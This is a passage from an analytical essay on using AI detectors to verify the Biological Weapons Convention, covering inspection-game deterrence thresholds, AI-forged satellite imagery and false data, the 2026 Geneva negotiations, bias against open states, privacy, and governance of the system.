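Finally, the law assumes that the sender adds a signal to the noise and cannot replace any of it. Bash and colleagues write that a message hidden in a digital file, such as an image, can instead grow in proportion to the file if the sender has a complete statistical model of the file and can make the altered file match that model. A factory that gave up some lawful production to make room for covert work might likewise keep its total purchases unchanged. But it would have less lawful product to sell, so a watcher who compared purchases with sales might still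 notice.

### How much detection is enough to deter

A detector that often fails may still persuade a government not to start a covert programme. *Inspection games*, a branch of game theory, deal with this kind of decision. Suppose a state gains *b* if it breaks a treaty undetected and loses *c* if inspectors catch it. With a detection probability of *p*, its expected gain from cheating is

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*

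Cheating is therefore worthwhile unless *p* is greater than *b* / (*b* + *c*). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for arms control.

If a state gains 10 from a secret weapon but loses 30 if exposed, the detection probability needed to deter it is 10 / 40, or 25%. At a detection probability of 20%, cheating has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2, so the state cheats. At 30%, the value is 7 − 9 = −2, so the state complies even though the detector would miss 70% of violations.

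The threshold is much higher for a state that badly wants the weapon or expects a mild punishment. If the state values the weapon at 90 and its loss from exposure at 10, the probability of detection has to exceed 90% to deter it. That probability has to account for every step that must happen before the state suffers the loss. If a detector has a 60% chance of raising an alarm, and investigators can confirm only half of the real cases it flags, the state faces at most a 30% chance of exposure.

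False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that complies may suffer anyway. Avenhaus includes this harm in a second version of the game. Suppose an innocent state has a 20% chance of a false accusation that would lower its payoff by 10. Compliance then has an expected value of −2 instead of zero, so the detection probability in the example has to exceed 30% instead of 25% to deter a violation. A more sensitive detector may therefore deter less if it also raises many more false alarms.

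Detection also has to come early enough for other states to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause development of the most advanced AI. In its example, about a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time is enough to deter a calculating government, but a reckless one that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

In Gan's model, the agreement also stays worthwhile for only a limited time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In the model's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years. Monitoring has to improve as the time to respond shrinks. The agreement remains worthwhile to both sides for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures come from an invented scenario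 with assumed national payoffs, so they illustrate the problem rather than predict how long a real agreement would last.

### Why publishing the method cuts both ways

A state decides whether to cheat based on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Suppose it will cheat only if it puts that chance below 25%. If the true chance is 40% but the state believes it is 10%, it will cheat, even though the detector would have deterred it had it known the true chance. If the watcher published test results that raised the state's estimate to 35%, the state would comply. But if the publication also showed how the detector worked, the state might find a way to reduce its chance of being caught to 15% and cheat after all.

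Game theory provides another reason to announce an inspection policy. When false alarms are harmful, an inspector who trusts a state to comply is tempted to stop inspecting, and then the state is tempted to cheat. In Avenhaus's model, the state always complies only if the inspector publicly and credibly commits to a policy. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) likewise assumes that the inspector tells the other side about the procedures in advance. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), calls this arrangement leadership.

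This is an argument for announcing how often inspections happen, but not where the next one will be. Avenhaus gives an example from Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, checking 5% of passengers should remove the average gain from fare dodging. But in 1997 the city's treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

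Targets can evade an AI detector if they can recognise what sets it off. Annett and colleagues argue that AI can strengthen deterrence by raising the chance that biological weapons work is detected, but that each use also reveals how investigators find violations. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the detector's tested detection probability and keep its exact features and threshold secret. Random inspections of sites that raised no alarm would also help, because nobody can avoid them by studying the detector.

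### False evidence in open sources

Governments faked evidence long before AI, but AI has made it much easier. On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users alter satellite images by typing a description. The nuclear analyst Matt Korda writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that a fake missile base would take about a minute to create. He made a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart.

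Google said each image carried a digital watermark that anyone could check with its software. Korda reports that researchers quickly disproved this, and adds that most people who see a picture online would not check anyway. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes alarm among journalists and open-source analysts, one of whom called the opportunities for abuse "literally boundless". Google withdrew the feature the next day while it worked on stronger safeguards.

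Bern (2026) reports in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* that Russian sources have used AI-generated videos during the war in Ukraine to claim territory that Russia had not captured.

Fakes also make genuine evidence less useful. Suppose one innocent site in 50 has a convincing fake made of it showing a missile silo. An anonymous picture of a silo then has a likelihood ratio of at most 50, however clear it is. Before such fakes were easy to make, the same picture might have been close to proof.

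A hidden party could also plant false signs of guilt to keep investigators busy. If an office can investigate 50 firms a month, 500 invented firms that looked as suspicious as the real buyers could occupy it for ten months. More subtly, a state could use AI to make its purchases resemble an ordinary research cycle or to feed false data to anomaly detectors, as Annett and colleagues describe. If the false data entered the training set, the detector could learn to treat the covert activity as normal.

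The best defence is to compare the data with sources that the forger does not control. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden under squares of copied trees on Yandex Maps, a Russian service. The repeated squares made the edit obvious, and images from other providers showed the buildings and paved areas underneath. An AI-generated forest could have been much more convincing, but the other providers' images would still have shown the site.

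Inspectors can check official records by comparing a random sample with their own measurements. Suppose a state reports 100 figures and falsifies ten. An inspector who checks 20 of the 100 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false figure. If the state falsifies only two, the chance falls to 36%, but the state also hides less.

If investigators discover a forgery, it may be better evidence than the record it replaced, because innocent companies have little reason to invent shipments. Investigators still have to find out who made it. The forged documents about uranium from Niger made Iraq look guilty, but they did not come from the Iraqi government. A rival, a fraudster or a teenager could now produce fake evidence of a missile base.

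### Whether AI favours hiding or finding

Annett and colleagues emphasise how AI could help a biological weapons programme escape detection. Besides producing false data, it could help design agents that current systems don't recognise and equipment that needs less space. It could also help run laboratories remotely, so that a programme could spread its work over several sites. They list these as possibilities and report no tests of them. They also accept that AI dramatically improves detection.

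Arterburn and colleagues are more optimistic about detection. In their summary, they suggest that evading detection may become impossible, which would require a detector that never misses. In their recommendations, they say only that proliferators may become unable "to have confidence that their activities are hidden from view". This second claim is much more plausible, and it is enough for deterrence, because a state that would be deterred by a 25% chance of exposure will comply if it thinks the chance is 30%. But their trade pilot did not test either claim against buyers who knew about the method.

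Military researchers are similarly divided. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* calls AI excellent at finding things in a cluttered background but easy to fool. A report from the American research organisation RAND, summarised in MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, lists hiding versus finding among four contests that AI may change, and notes that research on the subject is at an early stage. Armies hide from enemies who may fire at them within minutes, so their experience may not apply to a laboratory that has to stay hidden for years.

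Whether AI helps the hidden party more than it helps investigators probably depends on who creates the data. The hidden party gains more when it writes the records itself, as with preprints, laboratory notebooks and company websites, because plausible text and images now cost almost nothing to produce. Investigators gain more when many independent parties hold records of the same event. To disguise a purchase completely, a buyer would have to make the seller's invoice, the shipper's log, the customs form and the bank payment agree, and AI can compare all four much faster than a person could.

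A programme's size also affects how easily it can be hidden. An enrichment plant needs so much equipment from so many suppliers that a mistake somewhere is likely, and better software raises the chance that somebody will notice it. A biological programme with 60 staff may need little beyond what its cover activity already buys. AI could reduce those needs further, in which case even a very good detector might have nothing to find.

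## Deciding what an alarm may be used for

An alarm that justifies ten minutes of an analyst's time may be far too weak to justify accusing a government. Suppose acting against an innocent party does harm *h*, and acting against a guilty one brings a benefit *b*. If the probability of guilt is *p*, acting is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

In the example of the million firms, 1 alarm in 556 was real, or 0.18%. If finding a covert buyer is worth 1,000 times what a ten-minute check costs, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the check is worthwhile. But if accusing an innocent state does 20 times as much harm as accusing a guilty one does good, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Even a firm that showed three independent signs, and so was 94% likely to be a covert buyer, would fall just short.

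### Six uses of an alarm

The table ranks the main uses of an alarm by how strong the evidence for each must be. The figures in the last column are rough judgements, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Use | Cost of a mistake to an innocent party | Mistakes it can bear for each real case |
|---|---|---|
| Directing an analyst's time | Almost none | Hundreds |
| Asking a question | Staff time and some embarrassment | Dozens |
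| Refusing an export licence | A lost sale or a delayed laboratory | Several |
| Requesting an inspection | Disruption and a risk to commercial secrets | One or two |
| Accusing a state | Lasting suspicion, perhaps sanctions | At most one in 20 |
| Using force | Deaths | As close to none as possible |

An alarm that is often wrong can still justify a private question, because the answer is useful whether or not the suspicion is correct. Iraq's explanation of its growth medium, for example, gave inspectors a series of claims to check. A public question is close to an accusation, and even a private one warns a guilty party, which may then move equipment or destroy records. Before asking, analysts should save copies of anything that could disappear.

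A government can refuse an export licence because it sees a risk, without proving that the buyer works for a weapons programme, and it can reverse the decision later. However, the exporting country loses only a sale, while the importing country may have to wait for a vaccine plant, so the exporter is likely to set a lower threshold for refusal than the importer would think fair. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes a decades-long dispute of this kind. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals, and exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. That dispute would get worse if licensing officers began to refuse applications because of a score they could not explain.

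Inspections can clear an innocent laboratory as well as expose a guilty one. But Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that BWC members are wary of letting outsiders into laboratories that use proprietary technology. It adds that operators can clean up a biological site quickly, so finding nothing there is weak evidence of innocence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments felt that the request would itself be an accusation.

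A government that accuses another state has to persuade others who may not trust it. They can examine an invoice or a soil sample, but they have little way to check a score from a secret model. The accuser should therefore be able to make its whole case from the underlying records, without the score. The chance of making at least one false accusation also rises with the number of accusations. If a government made 20 independent accusations, each 95% likely to be right, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was false.

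Force requires the strongest evidence because nobody can undo it. The strike on al-Shifa and the claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes show that governments can resort to force on weak evidence even without AI.

The order is not fixed. A refused licence for urgently needed hospital equipment could do more harm than a discreet inspection.

### Why the BWC gives an alarm no next step

If an analyst at the IAEA finds something odd in a state's nuclear records, the agency can ask the state for an explanation, send inspectors, and report the matter to its governing board. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no comparable body. Smith and colleagues write that the treaty also lacks agreed procedures for members to assess, contest or act on an AI system's findings.

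Members have three formal routes, and all of them depend heavily on politics. Under Article V they can consult one another about a problem. Under Article VI they can complain to the UN Security Council. The UN Secretary-General can also investigate, but only if someone alleges that a biological weapon has been used, so a suspicious laboratory would not be enough.

Russia tried the first two routes in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Fluegel describes the Russian campaign about these laboratories as disinformation. The Article V meeting ended without agreement. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, three members voted against, and ten abstained. The accusation was poorly founded, but a well-founded one could also fail, because any of the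 five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The treaty's definition of a violation is another difficulty. The treaty bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, which diplomats call the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this criterion has the great advantage of covering pathogens nobody has discovered yet. But it also means a detector has no list of forbidden objects to search for. An alarm may show that an institute has a large fermenter and a dangerous microbe, but whether the institute has broken the treaty depends on what it wants them for.

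### The American proposal and the Geneva talks

In a 58-minute speech in September 2025, President Trump announced an AI verification system. It seemed to offer a way around these problems, but Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, was sceptical. In *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), he points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of the speech on biological weapons and that the White House published no accompanying plan.

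On 15 December 2025, officials from four American departments gave more detail at an event beside a BWC meeting in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said AI could flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect a biological incident early, improve the screening of DNA orders and help governments prepare their annual reports. He also said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but when he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he did not connect it with AI. By Zanders's account, the speakers sidestepped questions about how anyone would make sure that such a system worked.

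BWC members were already negotiating verification. In 2022 they had set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and it has to report to a review conference in 2027. The group decides by consensus, so a single member can block the report.

By February 2026, the treaty's members clearly agreed that the review conference should create another group on compliance and verification, open to all of them. The United States wanted the group to concentrate on the treaty's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy or convert any they have. Others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, including the promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. According to CBW Events, members also disagreed about whether every verification measure had to be legally binding.

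CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August negotiators had provisionally agreed on nearly all the points about what the new group might discuss, and on 93.5% of the draft report overall. But these agreements bind no one until members accept the whole report. The Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference was optimistic, but he warned that without a deal in December the process "risks imploding".

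The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, and members had five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

Even if they agree, the immediate result will be a forum for discussing verification methods, and there will still be no agreed next step after an AI alarm. The American proposal seems to have played little part in the talks. CBW Events' daily reports from February and August describe American positions on several subjects but mention no proposal for an AI verification system. But the reports are selective, and much of the August session was held in private.

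### What specialists expect

None of the specialists who responded to the announcement expects AI to decide whether a state has broken the treaty. They disagree about how much else it can do and whether the announcement was worth taking seriously.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was the most welcoming. In a statement after the speech, NTI said that it was good to have a head of state paying attention to biological weapons, and that AI could help identify meaningful signs of illicit work. It was planning its own pilot to test methods. But it wanted technology to be part of a larger package that included better annual reports, regular reviews of new science and a stronger secretariat for the treaty. It also proposed an assessment process modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts help a country judge how well it is prepared for health emergencies.

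NTI develops such methods itself, so it has an interest in their success. Its best evidence comes from searching trade records for nuclear buyers, which is easier than detecting prohibited activity in biology.

Fluegel, at the Carnegie Endowment, was hopeful for a different reason, the change in American policy. The United States had rejected a verification agreement in 2001 and had been lukewarm since. Russia, which often obstructs BWC business, called Trump's idea "brilliant". But Fluegel also reports that some experts now think true verification of the BWC may be impossible, because so much biotechnology is dual use.

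He therefore advised members to treat the speech as a political opportunity. For example, the United States could give poorer countries American AI tools for medical research and for writing their BWC reports. This would help the United States meet its treaty obligation to cooperate, and would appeal to a president who wants to export American technology.

Fluegel published this on 4 December 2025 and was already worried that the opportunity was being lost through inaction. Events later that month mostly supported that worry. The Trench reports that the United States submitted no working paper on its idea and that Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

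Zanders concluded that there was hardly a proposal to assess. He argues that the uses DiNanno listed had only tenuous links to the treaty and concerned what governments do at home and how they prepare for outbreaks, rather than verification. The list largely supports his argument. But the lack of an American plan does not show that AI would be useless to someone who had one.

James Revill heads the work on weapons of mass destruction at the UN's disarmament research institute. Before the speech, he wrote in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024) that open-source methods and microbial forensics, which traces where a germ came from, may now offer possibilities that did not exist in the late 1990s. He also sees a gap between what is technically possible and how member states view it, and if he is right, better software will not be enough. In October 2025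 he responded to the speech with *How AI can—and cannot—improve verification of the Biological Weapons Convention*. Zanders counts this article among several cautious responses that outlined how AI might support verification or help with the annual reports.

Annett and colleagues want enforcement to use AI systems built for the purpose instead of general chatbots. They want outsiders to be able to audit the systems' records and people to supervise the systems throughout. They also think the results will be legitimate only if many countries cooperate and agree on standards.

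Smith and colleagues, at SIPRI, are more doubtful. They found that such detection is largely untested, and they warn that many of the proposed sources, such as social media, preprints and genetic databases, are incomplete and easy to misread. They also think AI could worsen disagreements between states if there are no shared standards for choosing data and checking models.

Two language models screened the same biology papers, and their average scores differed by a factor of six. If one government's model flagged an institute and another's did not, each could cite its own result, and the treaty has no procedure for deciding between the two results.

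### A one-year trial

An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes starting with a much smaller step, a voluntary one-year trial without visits. An AI system would compare public data with the reports that BWC members file each year as *confidence-building measures*, which cover subjects such as high-security laboratories, vaccine factories, disease outbreaks and national laws. If the system found something odd, such as a laboratory that appears in one year's report but not the next, a person would review it. Another member could then decide whether to ask about it.

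For the trial, the report forms would get some extra machine-readable fields, and the treaty's website would display simple summaries. Poorer states would get templates, translation and small grants. The organisers would publish summaries for policymakers but not the code or the models.

The proposal would judge the trial by four things:

- whether the annual reports became more complete and consistent
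- how many clarifying exchanges the leads started, and how many of those exchanges settled the matter
- how many states took part
- whether participants found the process fair and not too burdensome

These are sensible tests of whether the system helps governments communicate, but they cannot show whether it can find a covert programme. Suppose the system produced 40 leads, governments asked 25 questions, and all 25 answers were satisfactory. The trial would count as a success, and it might well reduce mistrust. But the result would be the same whether there were no covert programmes or the system had missed three.

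The organisers could learn more by adding invented cases to a copy of the data and counting how many the system found. They should not add false entries to the real reports, because members must be able to trust those. The number of exchanges is also an ambiguous measure, since a system that raised more false alarms would start more exchanges.

The trial is voluntary, so a state with something to hide could stay out. It could also take part and file a report with no obvious inconsistencies. The trial would probably be most useful to honest states that want to show they are honest. Smith and colleagues suggest that a government could also use AI to check its own draft for inconsistencies before filing, which would save staff time and prevent some false alarms. They say nobody had used AI for BWC reports as of March 2026.

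The proposal also covers leads that turn out to reflect a lack of staff or equipment rather than bad faith. In those cases, the other members would offer training and money instead of criticism.

### Open states attract more alarms

An AI system can only raise an alarm about records it can see, and states differ greatly in what they reveal. According to the 2025 annual report of the BWC's support unit, as cited in Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 members filed confidence-building reports and 74 of them restricted access. Only 39 of the 189 members, or about 21%, therefore made their reports public. A system that relied on public reports alone would scrutinise only those states.

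The public cannot read a *restricted* report, but other member governments can. A system run by the members could therefore use 113 reports, nearly three times as many as a system run by a university could. It would still have no reports from the 76 members that did not file.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 laboratories, one of which is covert. The open country publishes usable records on 900 of them and the closed country on 50. Among laboratories with usable records, a detector flags 1% of the innocent ones and 90% of the covert ones.

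| | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with records | 900 | 50 |
| Expected false alarms | 9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of flagging the covert laboratory | 81% | 4.5% |

The open country gets 18 times as many false alarms as the other. If a newspaper ranked countries by number of alarms, the open one would look more suspicious, and its government might decide to publish less next year. The table also overstates the detector's performance, because a covert laboratory is less likely than an ordinary one to have records.

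Analysts can partly correct for this by reporting how much of each country they could see. If they investigated all the alarms in the open country and found innocent causes, that would be good reason for reassurance, because the search would probably have found a covert laboratory if there were one. A clean result in the closed country would provide almost no reassurance. Publishing the results this way would give states some credit for being open.

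A missing report is not good evidence of guilt either. Smith and colleagues found that only 60 members had filed every year since 2020, and that 35 had never filed since the reports began in 1987. They cite research suggesting that states usually fail to file because they lack staff and administrative capacity, rather than because of political resistance. If 40% of innocent states fail to file in a given year and 50% of guilty ones do, a missing report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25.

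### Total Information Awareness

Searches of this kind also affect people who have done nothing wrong. The best-known dispute over this concerned Total Information Awareness, a research programme that DARPA began in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, led the programme to develop software that could search large collections of government and commercial records, such as payments, travel and communications, for patterns that suggested a terrorist plot.

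Critics objected that the government would be searching the private lives of millions of people it had no reason to suspect. In 2003 DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, but Congress ended its funding that autumn. Congress allowed some of the research to continue elsewhere for foreign intelligence, where the public could see much less of it.

DARPA had also paid for research on protecting privacy by hiding names from analysts until they could show a good reason to see them, and by logging every search. Supporters of data mining, including Taipale, argued that such methods could reconcile it with civil liberties.

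In the example of the million firms, analysts would see the names of about 10,000 innocent firms if the software revealed names after one sign, but only about 100 if they had to wait for a second independent sign. The software would still have processed everybody's records, however, and a later government could change the rule about when to reveal names. People reasonably disagree about whether a computer search invades someone's privacy if no person sees the result.

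In its 2008 report on privacy and counter-terrorism, the US National Research Council rejected the automatic identification of terrorists. It thought that data mining for patterns could help people decide where to send investigators, but that nobody should arrest, search or deny rights to a person on the basis of the result alone. It therefore accepted the first use of an alarm in the ranking above and ruled out the more harmful ones unless there was other evidence. It also wanted agencies to test whether a programme was effective and lawful before they deployed it and regularly afterwards, and to give people a meaningful remedy if the programme wrongly harmed them.

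Taipale replies to the critics that real systems narrow the pool of candidates in stages. This answers the objection that false alarms would overwhelm investigators, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about privacy, because the first stage still searches the records of people nobody suspects.

Monitoring for biological weapons need not intrude much on people's privacy, since most of it concerns institutes and companies. A shipping record for a fermenter reveals little about anyone's private life, but a laboratory's door log may show that a scientist comes in at night, perhaps for a private reason such as a divorce or an illness. An analyst checking for unexplained night work needs only the number of people in the building each hour. The system could leave out the names unless an investigator had a specific reason to ask for them.

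### Who runs the system

A government that built the system alone could use its own secret intelligence and would probably work faster than a committee, but other states would have little reason to trust the results. Georgetown Security Studies Review expects some of them to resist any arrangement that seems to give control to one country, such as the United States, or to one company. Fluegel hopes the prospect of exporting American AI will attract Washington to his plan, but the same prospect may deter other states.

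The BWC's own support unit would be more widely acceptable, but it is very small, and Fluegel calls the treaty "heavily under-resourced". In February 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to expand the unit's role but left the number of new staff blank. Members would also have to decide who could change the detector's threshold, and whether a state could demand that the unit stop monitoring it.

Several institutes in different regions could also analyse the same public data separately. If institutes in Brazil, India and Sweden all found the same gap in a state's accounts, the state could not easily blame the finding on one rival's prejudice. Their agreement would make a mistake in the analysis less likely, but it would not be independent evidence of guilt, because they would have used the same data.

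Outsiders must be able to test the system, whoever runs it. Auditors from several countries could inspect the model, its training data and its logs under a duty of confidentiality, so that covert programmes would not learn how to evade detection. They could then publish the system's error rates and how these differed between open and closed states. Georgetown Security Studies Review also recommends random checks and deliberate attempts to break the system, since somebody may feed it false information to make a rival look guilty.

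### The right to answer

Under the same proposal, if the system raised a concern about a state, that state would receive a notification with the reasons and have a period to reply in writing. If questions remained, the members could consult under Article V. The system's output would include its uncertainties, and nobody would present it as a verdict.

The notification has to be specific for the reply to be useful. Suppose a system finds that a veterinary institute bought 2,000 kg of growth medium in a year, although its declared vaccine output would need only 500 kg. If the notification gives only a risk score of 0.87, the institute's government can do little except deny wrongdoing. With the two figures and their sources, the government might explain that the institute also supplies three other factories, and anybody could then ask those factories for their records.

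A state cannot properly answer evidence from a secret source, and other members cannot judge whether its answer is good. This is a strong reason to base such a system on open-source information, such as shipping records the state is allowed to see, even though secret intelligence might make the system more accurate.

The time allowed for a reply also matters. CBW Events notes that some delegations at the August talks had only one person available most of the time. A large foreign ministry might answer a technical question in two weeks, but a small one might need months and outside help, so a late reply should not count as an admission.

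If the explanation is confirmed, the operator should record it beside the original data and correct any mistake, or the same alarm may return every year. The operator should also send the explanation to everyone who received the alarm, because a licensing office in another country may already have refused the institute equipment as a result.

The BWC is a treaty between states, so this procedure would give the right of reply to the government, not the institute. That may do little to help a laboratory whose government is unwilling to defend it, or a scientist who loses a grant because her employer was once on a list. Laboratories, companies and individuals would need their own way to see what the system holds about them and have errors corrected, preferably through a body that did not raise the alarm.
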